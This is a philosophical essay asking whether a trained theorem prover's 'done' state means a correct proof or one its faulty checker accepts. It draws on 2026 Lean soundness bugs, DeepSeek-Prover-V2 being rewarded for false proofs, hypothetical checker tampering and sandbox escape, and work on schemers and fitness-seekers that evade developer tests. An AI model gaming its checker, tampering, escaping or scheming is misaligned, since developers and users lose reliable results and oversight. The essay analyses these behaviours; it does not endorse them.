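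*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) makes the idea more exact. A theory gives a condition for having each content, and the theory is indeterminate if some state meets the conditions for two or more contents. A state's indeterminacy profile is the set of contents whose conditions it meets. On a basic form of teleosemantics, the profile includes whatever had to be the case for the state to work as it did in past successes. The profile of "done" would include at least *correct*, *accepted by the original checker*, *accepted by the program in place* and *rewarded*.

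Bergman proposes that such a theory must meet the same two criteria as a determinate theory. It must account well for the roles we expect content to play (theoretical adequacy) and for the contents people ascribe before they have any theory (extensional adequacy).

Bergman lists three theoretical roles for content. It sets a standard that a state can fail to meet, it makes sense of the behaviour the state causes, and it is something the state carries information about.

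On the standard-setting role, Bergman suggests that each content in the profile sets its own standard, so a state can be right in some respects and wrong in others. "Done" meets all four standards in the ordinary case, three in the bug case, two after tampering and one after an escape. This seems a fair description, although nothing in the theory implies that the four should count equally. A critic could object that a correct representation is just a true one, and that truth doesn't come in degrees. Bergman replies that propositions, not states, are true or false, and that one state may go with several propositions.

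The profile also does well on information, because "done" is almost equally good evidence that a proof is correct and that the original checker accepts it. Suppose that "done" comes on for half of the model's submissions, including the 40% that are correct and, if it ever appeared, the bug proof. When "done" is on, the chance that the proof is correct is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance that the original checker accepts it is higher by only two in a trillion. Bergman also wants to rank the contents in a profile. In the frog's case, the state is better evidence of a speck than of an insect, but the snap makes more sense if there is an insect. No such ranking separates *correct* from *accepted* in training, where the two always occur together.

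Making sense of behaviour is harder. Submitting an ordinary proof makes sense whether the model takes it to be correct or acceptable. But suppose the model has recognised that the bug proof is invalid and sure to pass. A goal of correctness gives it a reason to hold the proof back, while a goal of acceptance gives it a reason to submit. If the goal has both contents, we can't tell from the profile which action makes sense. Bergman deliberately leaves desires out of the account, but in a trained model they are more worrying than beliefs. There is still a fact about what the model would do, and an indeterminacy realist can accept it, giving up only the claim that one content explains it.

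Extensional adequacy depends on what sort of state "done" is. People describe the content of a simple state like the frog's in different ways, and a theory that assigns it several contents can treat each description as partly right. But nearly everyone agrees about the contents of ordinary human beliefs, so a theory that gave the belief that it is raining several unrelated contents would fail this test. Bergman answers that a state's role in reasoning narrows its profile. If many different cues can produce a state, its content can't be any one of them, and if the state feeds into many different actions, its content can't be tied to the success of any one action. Its content is instead the condition that makes all its uses succeed, which is rain in the case of the belief that it is raining.

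The result for a prover therefore depends on how it uses "done". If the state only triggers a submission, it is like the frog's, and several contents would be acceptable. If the model also uses the state to decide whether to build on a lemma or what to prove next, the range of acceptable contents should narrow, but probably not to *correct* alone. A lemma that the checker has wrongly accepted will still pass when a later proof relies on it, so acceptance would also make all of these uses succeed. Using the theorem to predict the result of a calculation would be different, because a false theorem can predict the wrong number.

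In his 2021 paper, Bergman defended the view by comparing it with vagueness. "Bald" has no exact boundary, yet people communicate well with it. He has since withdrawn that argument. If "tall" had a profile containing "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and so on, the profile would have a sharp edge, which vague words seem to lack. The comparison also fits "done" poorly. The bug proof is definitely invalid and the checker would definitely accept it, so it isn't a borderline case of validity.

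### Whether some properties are better suited to be meant

Bergman's profile is useful only if it excludes some contents, and Kripke's problem casts doubt on whether it can. Every past success of the frog also fits the pattern "insects before a certain date, and air-gun pellets after it". To exclude such contents, Bergman relies on a distinction between natural and artificial kinds of resemblance, but leaves other philosophers to explain it.

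David Lewis offered an explanation in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that others are more or less natural depending on how simply we can define them in terms of those. More natural properties are more eligible to be meant, so when two interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct. On this view, a person means plus rather than quus because the definition of quus needs an extra clause. Unlike the theories in the previous sections, this explanation does not appeal to successful action, causal laws or selection.

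Kripke had already considered an appeal to simplicity. He objected that simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone means, but it can't help us work out what fact either one describes. Lewis can answer that naturalness, like fit with the person's behaviour, is part of what makes an interpretation correct, rather than evidence about meaning.

To define acceptance by the original checker as "correct, or identical to the bug proof", we need both the definition of correctness and the whole text of the bug proof. *Correct* is therefore the simpler content, and Lewis's theory selects it for the same reason that it selects plus. The theory gives the same result for a model trained with a perfect checker, which is attractive because the two models have identical parameters.

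One could reply that if we start with acceptance, correctness becomes the complicated property, "accepted, but not identical to the bug proof". Lewis would answer that we can't choose where to start, because definitions must begin from the perfectly natural properties. But starting from physics may not favor *correct*. A recorded reward is a pattern of charge in a memory chip. A valid proof can exist as charge, ink or sound, and validity is hard to define in terms of any of these. If eligibility depends on closeness to physics, the most eligible content could be the reward. A defender could say that reward, as a general kind, can also take many physical forms, but then it is unclear where either property, or plus, belongs on Lewis's scale.

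*Correct* is clearly the more natural property for a mathematician, who has many uses for it but rarely needs a list of one program's faults. An engineer debugging the checker might disagree. For other tasks, passing the checker may be the simpler property. For example, a specification for payroll software might run to hundreds of pages of exceptions, while its test suite contains 20 short examples.

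We could also ask which property is simpler for the model, meaning easier to learn given its architecture and earlier training. Cohen's assumption about bias raises the same question, which experiments could investigate. This theory would differ from Lewis's, in which naturalness doesn't vary from one thinker to another. It would also be open to Kripke's objection about dispositions. A bias helps explain which texts turn "done" on, but a model biased towards simple rules could still be making mistakes when it follows them.

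Lewis also allowed that behaviour can outweigh naturalness. In the one run in 100,000 where the bug proof appears and earns a reward, "done" might come to respond to it reliably. *Accepted* would then fit the model's behaviour slightly better, but *correct* would still be simpler, and Lewis did not say how to weigh behaviour against naturalness.

### Nothing to know, or no way to know

Someone who says we can't tell whether "done" is about correctness or acceptance might mean that the state has several contents, that it has one content nobody can discover, or that it has a single content broad enough to include the bug proof.

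| View of "done" | Is it an error when the bug proof turns it on? | What further evidence could do |
|---|---|---|
| It has several contents | yes by one of them, no by the others | nothing, since no fact is missing |
| It has one undiscoverable content | there is a definite answer | it could never reveal the answer |
| It means *correct or the bug proof* | no | it could help to establish this content |

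Timothy Williamson holds the corresponding view of vague words, on which there is an exact height at which a person becomes tall, and nobody can find out what it is. Bergman notes that few philosophers have been persuaded. A defender of a hidden content for "done" would need to say what makes it the content. The model with the faulty checker and the model with the perfect one have identical parameters, so if "done" has a different content in each, the difference must come from something outside both models, such as the developers' intentions or the checkers themselves.

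Having the single broad content *correct or accepted* is different from having the two contents *correct* and *accepted*. The bug proof meets the one standard that the broad content sets, but it violates one of the two standards that the separate contents set. Davidson thought that several ways of ascribing contents to a person could be equally good and each complete, whereas Bergman thinks that a complete description has to mention all the contents.

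Learning might help to distinguish these views. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore a speck when it has just heard the pop of an air gun. It would be strange to say that the frog now overlooks things its state represents, and we would rather say that the state was always about food and the frog has become better at finding it. Now suppose the developers discover the bug proof, repair the checker and continue training until "done" stays off for that text. By the same reasoning, "done" was always about correctness. But Bergman concedes, following a suggestion by Peter Schulte, that the content might instead have changed with the training. "Done" would then have been true of the bug proof before the repair and false of it afterwards, even though the proof was invalid throughout.

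## How easily real checkers accept wrong answers

So far the bug proof and its probability have been invented, but some of the arguments depend on how far-fetched such a proof really is. Under asymmetric dependence, a symbol's content depends on which worlds are nearest to ours. In his footnote about water, Fodor includes a lookalike in the content only if only accident kept the thinker from meeting it. If a real checker would accept a wrong proof only after an enormous coincidence, a theory of this kind could exclude the bug proof from the content.

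### Why people trust a kernel

Most of Lean is a front end, which reads source files, runs tactics and displays messages. It is too large for anyone to vouch for all of it, so Lean sends each finished proof term to a much smaller kernel to be checked. If a tactic builds a faulty term, the kernel rejects it, and the mistake doesn't produce a false theorem.

A soundness bug in the kernel removes this protection. People usually discover such a bug through a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so one proof of it would let someone "prove" any theorem.

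The kernel also depends on more than its own rules. Lean 4, officially released in 2023, added several extensions to the kernel, according to Broekhoff (2025). The kernel uses an outside library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and the Lean runtime manages its memory. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a Claude agent tested a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code but found one in the runtime, which every Lean proof relies on. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that soundness bugs have also turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

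### The record from March to September 2026

According to Stérin, a March 2026 search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel.

Lean's clean record lasted about four months, until its developers fixed a kernel soundness bug on 22 July. Patrick Hulin had discovered the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), plays down the danger on the grounds that the bug mattered only if a hostile program was running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

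Three days later, Ramana Kumar published the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post with long excerpts from de Moura's account, gives this sequence of events.

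The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. De Moura calls this an error in the program, since the theory behind Lean was sound. Lean's front end would have caught the bad definition, so the "disproof" had to submit it directly to the kernel. The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated fault in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the bug worked even against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

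The developers then looked for more faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 kernel changes and labels five of them as fixes for definite soundness problems. Those five include the two from July, and two of the five also affected people who used Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* adds several more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one of these after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent built two different false proofs from it. Nanoda rejected both but accepted a false proof based on another of the August faults.

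Two of the August faults make "accepted by the original checker" less definite than it seems. In one, the result when the kernel compared two terms could depend on which comparisons it had already made. In the other, a memory error could occur only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, so the same version of Lean might accept a text on a training server but not on a laptop. The phrase therefore covers at least two properties, acceptance on the machines used in training and acceptance on any machine, and these could differ even if nobody changed the program.

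*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a 9 September report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in Lean outside the kernel. Lean has both a logical definition and a compiled version of a certain operation on text, and in an extreme case the two gave different results. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. If a user asks Lean which axioms the proof relies on, the list includes an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiler. A checker that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would therefore reject the proof, but one that doesn't check the list could accept it.

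Kernels therefore have some faults, and strong models can find them when asked. There is much less evidence about how often a model would submit a proof that exploits one when rewarded for proving theorems. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post from September 2026, raises the possibility that training has already produced some of these proofs. Max, a co-author, says it is unclear whether OpenAI's people found all their bugs deliberately or whether some came up when a model was gaming its reward.

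Max has bet $256 that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator, attract the attention of experienced Lean users and fool them for at least 48 hours. Thomas, a Lean programmer who took the other side, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by models. But he thinks false proofs are brittle. For example, if someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

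### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The best evidence about training comes from a prover that DeepSeek released in April 2025. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. The larger model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition. To the researchers' surprise, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. It often used an unusual technique involving the sizes of finite sets, which the paper presented as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

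Lean users soon noticed that the two examples in the paper's appendix didn't seem to prove anything. They worked out the cause in Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) on the Lean community's forum, and Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025) summarises the findings. The proofs contained a gap. The front end of Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, normally reports such gaps, but the unusual technique triggered a bug that suppressed the report, and the theorem never reached the kernel. DeepSeek's previous prover had judged proofs by Lean's warnings and errors, and one of its developers said that the new one probably did the same, in which case a proof passed if Lean reported no problems.

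Two of the 13 extra solutions therefore did come from a Lean fault, as reported. Several users suspected the others because the small model used the same technique so often, but DeepSeek had not released those proofs. Users rechecked all 439 of the larger model's published solutions to another benchmark and found only one false proof, which relied on the same fault.

One user, Patrick Massot, objected when others called this a soundness bug. He pointed out that the term refers to the kernel, and that the main failure was a pipeline that didn't check whether the kernel had accepted the proof. He was right about the term. But the reward depended on the whole pipeline, and even a flawless kernel can't reject a theorem that never reaches it. So for a question about what training shaped, the checker is the whole pipeline, not just the kernel.

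Nobody in the thread had DeepSeek's training records, but some evidence suggests that training rewarded these proofs. The developer had not seen the trick in the previous prover's output, and one user said the small model used it "completely out of the blue". But Rute wondered why a model that had found a way to close any goal didn't use it everywhere. Another user answered that training might have stopped too soon.

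The training algorithm could have strengthened such a trick quickly. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 submissions, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If 16 of the 32 attempts pass, the average reward is 1/2, so each passing attempt is 1/2 above average. If only one passes, the average is 1/32, and that attempt is 31/32 above average. A false proof is most likely to be the only passing attempt when the model can't find a real proof, and it then gets nearly twice the credit of a real proof for a problem the model solves half the time.

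If this did happen, DeepSeek's model resembles the one run in 100,000 in which the bug proof turns up. Its training history no longer fits both readings equally well, because some of the rewarded answers were wrong. The running example's invented probability may also be far too low for a checker like DeepSeek's. If one in 439 of the example's roughly four million accepted proofs were false, there would be about 9,000 false proofs, compared with the expected 0.00001. This is only a rough guide, since DeepSeek published one proof per problem after many attempts.

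A user called GasStationManager commented that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it finds one, "because as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs". This assumes that the model falsely believes its proof is correct. The false proofs are equally good evidence that the model believes, correctly, that its proof will pass the checker.

### Ranking the three cases

Lewis's ranking of worlds lets us compare the bug case with tampering and escape. The bug case needs only one tiny miracle, a change in the random draw behind the model's answer.

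If the developers have locked the checker's files, tampering needs a second tiny miracle to unlock them at the right moment. We could instead suppose that the developers set the permissions differently when they built the training environment, but history would then diverge weeks earlier. Lewis ranks a perfect match with history above avoiding small violations of law, so the world with the second miracle is nearer. An escape that ends with a false reward in the log needs a third miracle, because the model has to get out of the sandbox and then into the machine that keeps the log.

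| Case | Tiny miracles needed | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | 1 | the text that the model submits |
| Tampering | 2 | the model's action; the lock on the checker's files |
| Escape | 3 | the model's action; the sandbox; access to the log |

The exact numbers don't matter much, since Lewis gave no way to count small miracles, but the order seems right for a well-protected system. Real systems may be less protected. As Thomas explains in the post about the wager, a Lean source file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these can write to the disk. If the developers haven't isolated the checker, a submission could overwrite it. Tampering would then be as close a possibility as exploiting the bug, since it would need only a different text.

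A sandbox can fail in the same way. For example, developers may believe they have sealed a model's training environment when a configuration error has left it connected to the internet. The post about the wager mentions recent breaches, including one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported.

The sandbox would then already be open, so the model could act outside the intended environment without a miracle. The developers would be wrong about how far away an escape was, and a theory that relies on nearness would make the content of "done" depend on a setting that nobody had checked.

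### Near for one model and remote for another

Nearness in Lewis's sense is different from probability. Programs that sample text from a model often start from a number called a seed, which determines all the random choices that follow. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so if the model has a 1 in 10¹² chance of writing the bug proof, around 18 million seeds would lead to it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, many more seeds would, but in both cases we would have to change only the seed, which is a tiny difference. The two cases are therefore about equally near, although one is a billion times more probable.

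Suppose a much weaker model has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of producing the bug proof. The expected number of seeds that lead to the proof is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so almost certainly none do. To get the proof from this model, we would have to change many of its random choices separately or give it different parameters, which would mean a different training history. Exploiting the checker's fault is therefore a near possibility for the able model but a remote one for the weak model.

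The discoveries of 2026 suggest that the strongest models can now find faults in checkers, at least when someone asks them to look. In training, the prompt is instead a theorem to prove. What a prover is allowed to submit also matters. Lean accepted the Collatz proof only because its author could send a definition directly to the kernel. A prover limited to ordinary proof steps couldn't do this, however capable it was.

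If content depended on nearness, it could change as a model improved. By the standard in Fodor's footnote, "done" might mean *correct* in the weak model and *correct or the bug proof* in the strong one. Suppose developers keep training one model until it is likely enough to write the bug proof that some seed would make it do so. The content of "done" would then change, even if the model never wrote the bug proof and used "done" exactly as before. Installing the fix of 28 July could change it back.

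This is hard to accept, because a mathematician who studies Lean's kernel until they could construct a false proof doesn't start to mean something different by "proved". A defender of nearness might reply that the mathematician's other beliefs and the way colleagues use the word fix its meaning, and that a theorem prover may have neither such beliefs nor colleagues. But then those beliefs and colleagues would fix the meaning, and the distance to the bug proof would matter only where they were missing.

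There is a better case for letting content vary with the ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. On Neander's theory, for instance, a model that learned to check each step might come to represent validity itself. Recognising invalid proofs is a separate ability from writing false ones that pass. According to the post about the wager, Claude and anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could see that it was a cheat, though the reviewers had not discovered the fault it exploited. DeepSeek's small model could produce proofs that exploited a fault, but nothing in the thread suggests that it could recognise them as invalid.

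## Whose selection counts, the training update or the developers

A training update responds only to the reward, but a model's developers respond to other things too. Lean users found DeepSeek's false proofs by reading them, and Lean's developers repaired the kernel after learning that it had accepted an invalid proof. The model's developers choose a checker because they think it accepts correct proofs and rejects incorrect ones, and they may discard a model that cheats. If a state's content depends on selection, this wider process might select for correctness even though the update follows the reward.

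### Two routes to the released model

In the causal graph below, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Two routes lead from an answer to the model that people end up using:

- answer → checker's verdict → recorded reward → update → released model
- answer → developers' inspection → decision to repair, retrain or release → released model

Once the reward for a proof is logged, the proof's correctness makes no further difference to the training update. It can still affect which model the developers release. If a mathematician finds a mistake in a proof that the checker accepted, the developers may go back to an earlier copy of the model, even though the proof earned a reward.

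Correctness also helps explain why the developers use this particular checker. Suppose they tried three checkers and dropped two for accepting bad proofs. Every training update then depends on a checker they kept because its verdicts matched the proofs' correctness.

The argument is strongest when developers have caught the prover exploiting the checker. Suppose an early version exploited some other fault, and the developers noticed, repaired the checker and resumed training from a copy saved before the exploitation began. The old checker would then have actually accepted incorrect proofs, and the developers would have selected for correctness rather than for acceptance by that checker.

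### Faults that nobody has found

Nothing like this happened with the bug proof. Suppose the developers read 1,000 accepted proofs before releasing the model. Since 40% of submissions pass, the chance that they read the bug proof is 1,000 × 10⁻¹² / 0.4, or about 1 in 400 million. They would almost certainly make the same decisions as with a perfect checker.

An undiscovered fault has therefore had no effect on selection by either route. This is awkward for both readings of "done", because the model has been selected neither for rejecting the bug proof nor for accepting it.

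A defender of *correct* could reply that developers who penalised other faults were selecting against the exploitation of faults in general. But the surviving models are the ones the developers didn't catch. Their survival fits *correct* and *accepted, and good enough to pass the developers' inspection* equally well. On the second reading, the developers are a slower and more careful checker. Unlike a program, they would withdraw their verdict if someone showed them the mistake. But that is a claim about what they would do with the bug proof, so it relies on a case that training never reached and not on past selection.

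### What the teacher meant

Unlike the update, the developers also have an intention. They wanted correct proofs and could say so. This recalls Dretske's learning period, whose lessons fitted *dog or fox* as well as *dog*. One could say that the pupil learned *dog* because the teacher meant *dog*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected that this brings the teacher's intentions into a theory that was supposed to explain meaning without presupposing any.

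Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, raise a similar worry about artefacts. We might say that a nutcracker has the function of opening nuts because its maker intended it to open them. If we then explain the maker's intention by appeal to functions, the explanation is circular.

For a trained model, we could avoid the circle by explaining the developers' thoughts through their own evolution and learning, and then using those thoughts to explain the model's states. "Done" would then have what philosophers call derived meaning, like the sign "%", which means *percent* because people use it that way. But people who use "%" know the sign, whereas the developers may never have located "done" inside the network. Developers can also fail to teach what they intend, just as a teacher who means to teach "elm" but only ever points at beeches teaches the pupil to recognise beeches. At most, an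 intention might decide between contents that fit the training equally well, as they do in the running example.

The other reply is to describe the developers' selection without mentioning their intentions. Bigelow and Pargetter point out that toolmakers may copy a well-balanced hammer for generations, knowing only that hammers of that shape work well. The shape has the function of balancing the hammer, although nobody planned it. We could likewise treat the developers as a mechanism that copies some models and deletes others, and ask which properties of the proofs determined which models were copied.

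This removes the circularity but weakens the connection with correctness. The developers intended every proof to be correct, but the mechanism responds only to the errors they detect. A defender can appeal to the intention or give a purely causal account, though it is hard to see how the causal account could match the intention exactly.

### The behavioural selection model

Some AI safety researchers use causal graphs of this kind to predict a model's goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the principle that training strengthens the internal patterns that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns strengthened. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a second model. A higher reward gives the patterns behind the agent's actions more influence on how the agent behaves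 once people are using it, which Mallen and Shlegeris call influence through deployment.

To estimate how strongly training favours a goal, we place the goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would increase that influence. Three kinds of goal do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want the influence itself, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that the influence would help them get, such as long-term power, so they seek reward as a means.
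- Kludges are mixtures of narrower goals, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the second model in another, which together earn the maximum reward.

In the idealised case, all three behave the same way in training, so they receive the same rewards. They would behave differently afterwards. A schemer might try to seize power when it has the chance, while a kludge might go on much as before.

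Training can strengthen a goal even if achieving that goal does not cause selection. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log files. If the easiest way to get one is to pass the tests, the agent also earns the reward that drives the update, so training strengthens its goal. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, the edit does not help the goal survive.

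When several goals do equally well, Mallen and Shlegeris appeal to "implicit priors", their term for every influence on the outcome other than selection by behaviour. Training may favour a goal that takes fewer parameters to represent or less reasoning to act on. A model's earlier training on human text also matters. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them.

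Mallen and Shlegeris expect that whenever the reward is flawed, the goals developers intend will be less than maximally fit. The disadvantage is tiny in the running example, where a model that wanted correct proofs would miss only the reward for the bug proof. That is an expected 0.00001 rewards out of about four million in the training run. Almost any of the listed implicit priors could outweigh it. If a checker's faults were as easy to exploit as those in DeepSeek's, the disadvantage could be large.

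The behavioural selection model is not a theory of content, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that a model contains anything resembling a belief or a motivation. They note that their definition is broad enough to describe any behaviour as a collection of motivations, each active in its own context. They also point out that training might change an agent's beliefs without changing its goal. An agent that loses reward for refusing to cheat on a faulty test might come to want to cheat, or it might come to believe that the developers want it to. In these two cases, the agent would behave differently if the developers convinced it that they disapproved of cheating. The graph also leaves out how an agent's goals might change if it reflected on them, which could matter more than selection.

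### What the developers' tests favour

Mallen and Shlegeris add a further stage, developer iteration, because companies test a model before deciding whether to release it. A model that aims to maximise reward does perfectly in training but may fail these tests, so that goal is no longer among the fittest.

*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one such test, called an "honest test". Developers give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated container and tell it the truth about the situation, though the test works only if the model believes them. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even though it knows that the developers may then refuse to release it.

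The essay divides fitness-seekers further. Some want reward for the whole attempt, and others want the return on a single action, which is the sum of the later rewards with more distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The two goals lead to the same behaviour when there is one reward at the end of an attempt, as in the running example. They can conflict if Lean's marks on separate steps also affect the reward. "Wants reward" is therefore ambiguous, and training with only a final reward does not resolve the ambiguity.

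A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to be the model people use. It would turn down the reward in an honest test, because developers might not release a model that took it. Developers who keep rejecting visible reward-seekers may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer. Redwood Research argues that competition makes this more likely, because a developer whose models keep failing has to release a flawed model, train against the warning signs or fall behind.

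The developers' selection adds a step to the causal chain that bears on what the model represents. A correct proof led to acceptance, then to a reward, then to an update, and now also to a release. A model with the goal of producing correct proofs would pass the developers' tests, but so would a model with the goal of being released, if it pursued that goal skilfully enough. The tests do count against a simple desire for reward, which had seemed the most likely goal under Whyte's principle about basic desires.

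### Functions that look forward

Both routes so far rely on a history of selection. Bigelow and Pargetter instead define functions by what a trait would do. On their account, a trait has a function if it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of survival in its natural habitat. A bee's sting has a function even though most bees never use it, and it had one in the first bee that grew it, before selection had acted on it. For artefacts, they suggest replacing survival with a propensity for selection.

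This seems to suit the bug proof, which has no history either. But we need to know what counts as survival for the model's disposition to submit proofs when "done" is on. It could be reinforcement by the training update, which follows any acceptance, including acceptance of the bug proof, or it could be continued use by people, which depends on what they find out.

Suppose that each accepted proof nobody complains about adds 1 unit to the model's prospects of remaining in use, and each false proof that somebody exposes costs 99. If q is the chance that users discover the error in the bug proof, submitting it changes the model's prospects on average by

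(1 − q) × 1 − q × 99 = 1 − 100q

The submission helps if q is below 1% and does harm if q is higher. People would probably examine a false proof of a famous conjecture closely, as they did the "disproof" of Collatz, but a false lemma in a batch of thousands may never be read. It would be strange if the content of "done" depended on how interesting the theorem was.

Bigelow and Pargetter's theory also relies on the idea of a natural habitat, and a model has at least two: the training environment and wherever people use it. They concede that the idea is unclear for domestic animals, which are perhaps the closest comparison to models. In *Proper environment and the SEP account of biological function*, Bertrand (2011) argues that their definition is circular because it describes an organ's habitat as a healthy, functioning system.

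We also can't treat whatever environment the creature is in as the proper one. Bertrand imagines a miner trapped underground with little air, who survives because her heartbeat is weak and her breathing is shallow. Her heart and lungs are malfunctioning, and she is lucky that they are. The reward for the bug proof is the same kind of luck if the prover's proper environment has a sound checker, but if that environment includes the faulty checker, the prover is working as it should. Bertrand suggests counting as proper the environments in which selection favours the trait, but training and use both qualify, so we still have to decide whose selection counts.

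### Nanay's test with the baboons

Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, defines function using nearby possible worlds instead of a habitat. A trait has the function of doing something if, in some relatively close world, doing it contributes to the organism's fitness, and that world is closer to the actual one than any world where the trait does the same thing without contributing. The actual world itself is excluded from the comparison. *Teleosemantics without Etiology* turns this into a theory of content, in which a state represents whatever the organism would benefit from having the state carry information about.

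Nanay restricts the theory to simple states that directly guide actions, such as reaching for a cup, and excludes beliefs and desires. The theory could therefore apply to the "done" state if that state only triggers a submission, but not if the model also reasons with it.

Taken literally, the definition gives "done" both contents. In the closest worlds where the random draws differ slightly, the checker still accepts correct proofs and rejects the others, so information about correctness and information about acceptance are equally useful. Nanay accepts this sort of result for male baboons, which sometimes pick up an infant during a fight, perhaps to protect it and perhaps because the opponent won't risk hurting it. He says the behaviour has both functions, and identifies the main one by supposing the infant is not the baboon's own. If picking it up would still help the baboon, the main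 function is self-defence.

We can do the same for the model by supposing that the checker accepts some incorrect outputs or rejects some correct ones. We also assume that training continues while people use the model, so that both kinds of benefit are available.

| Supposition | If the benefit is reinforcement | If the benefit is continued use |
|---|---|---|
| The bug proof passes and nobody notices | submitting it helps | submitting it helps |
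| The bug proof passes and users find the error | submitting it helps | submitting it harms |
| A broken checker rejects a valid proof | submitting it harms | submitting it helps, if users check it themselves |

If we count reinforcement as the benefit, it depends on acceptance in every row, even after the checker breaks. If we count continued use, the benefit depends on correctness when users check the proofs and on acceptance when they don't. The counterfactuals are fairly clear once we have chosen a benefit, but they don't determine which one to choose.

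In biology, the relevant benefit to an organism is fitness, because natural selection depends on it. A trained model has no equally clear equivalent. As with Whyte's principle, reinforcement is relevant to a model with fixed parameters only if we suppose that training resumes.

Nanay lets the purpose of an explanation determine which worlds are relatively close. An engineer studying the update might count worlds where the checker breaks as close, and a mathematician deciding whether to rely on the model might count those where users find the error. Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, objects that this makes a trait's function depend on somebody's interests. A theory of content that depends on interests in this way is also circular, because having an interest already requires thoughts with content. This is the same difficulty that arose with the teacher's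 intentions, except that it now concerns the interests of whoever is explaining the model.

Artiga's other examples don't depend on anyone's interests. If a person's optic nerve is damaged, the retina's response to light does no good in the nearest worlds where it occurs, so on Nanay's definition the retina loses its function. Similarly, if reinforcement is the benefit and the machine that passes rewards to the algorithm fails, "done" might lose its content until someone repairs the machine.

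On Nanay's account, an artefact's function depends on what would serve the goals of the people who use it. The Slinky began as a spring for equipment on warships, but its function now is to walk down stairs, because people use it as a toy. A mathematician who wants true theorems would then give "done" the function of indicating correctness, and someone competing for a benchmark score would give an identical copy the function of indicating acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a column of mercury, which responds to both temperature and air pressure and can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Few people would say that the mercury itself represents one and not the other. If the model's states are like this, they have content for their users, but they may or may not have any for the model.

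### A copy with no past

The choice between history and present dispositions matters most for Swampman, an accidental copy of Davidson. On a historical theory, Swampman's states at first have no content. Bigelow and Pargetter find such results hard to believe. They argue that hearts would still have functions even if the whole world had come into existence five minutes ago.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why a historical theorist might accept the result. Suppose someone has a heart attack just as an exact double appears, with the same blocked artery. The original's heart is failing to do what hearts were selected for doing. The double's heart has no such history, so it has no function to fail at. On such a theory, a trained model whose "done" means *correct* makes a mistake when it submits the bug proof, but an accidental copy that submits the same text does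 not. On Nanay's theory, if their surroundings are alike, either both make a mistake or neither does.

Lalor takes a position between these, arguing that content requires a causal history but that evolution and learning are only two of the processes that could supply one. Any process will do if it keeps a structure in place because the structure fits its surroundings. Lalor imagines a process that moves Swampman from planet to planet and leaves him on one where the air suits his lungs and the light suits his eyes. His states could then acquire content, although nothing inside him had changed.

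Suppose developers found a model whose parameters matched the prover's by chance, tested it on a thousand theorems and kept it because it did well. No training update would have shaped this model, so the developers' choice would be the only selection in its history. They would have kept it for producing accepted proofs if they judged it by running the checker, or for producing proofs in which they could find no mistake if they read the proofs themselves.

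## Whether several independent checkers favour correctness

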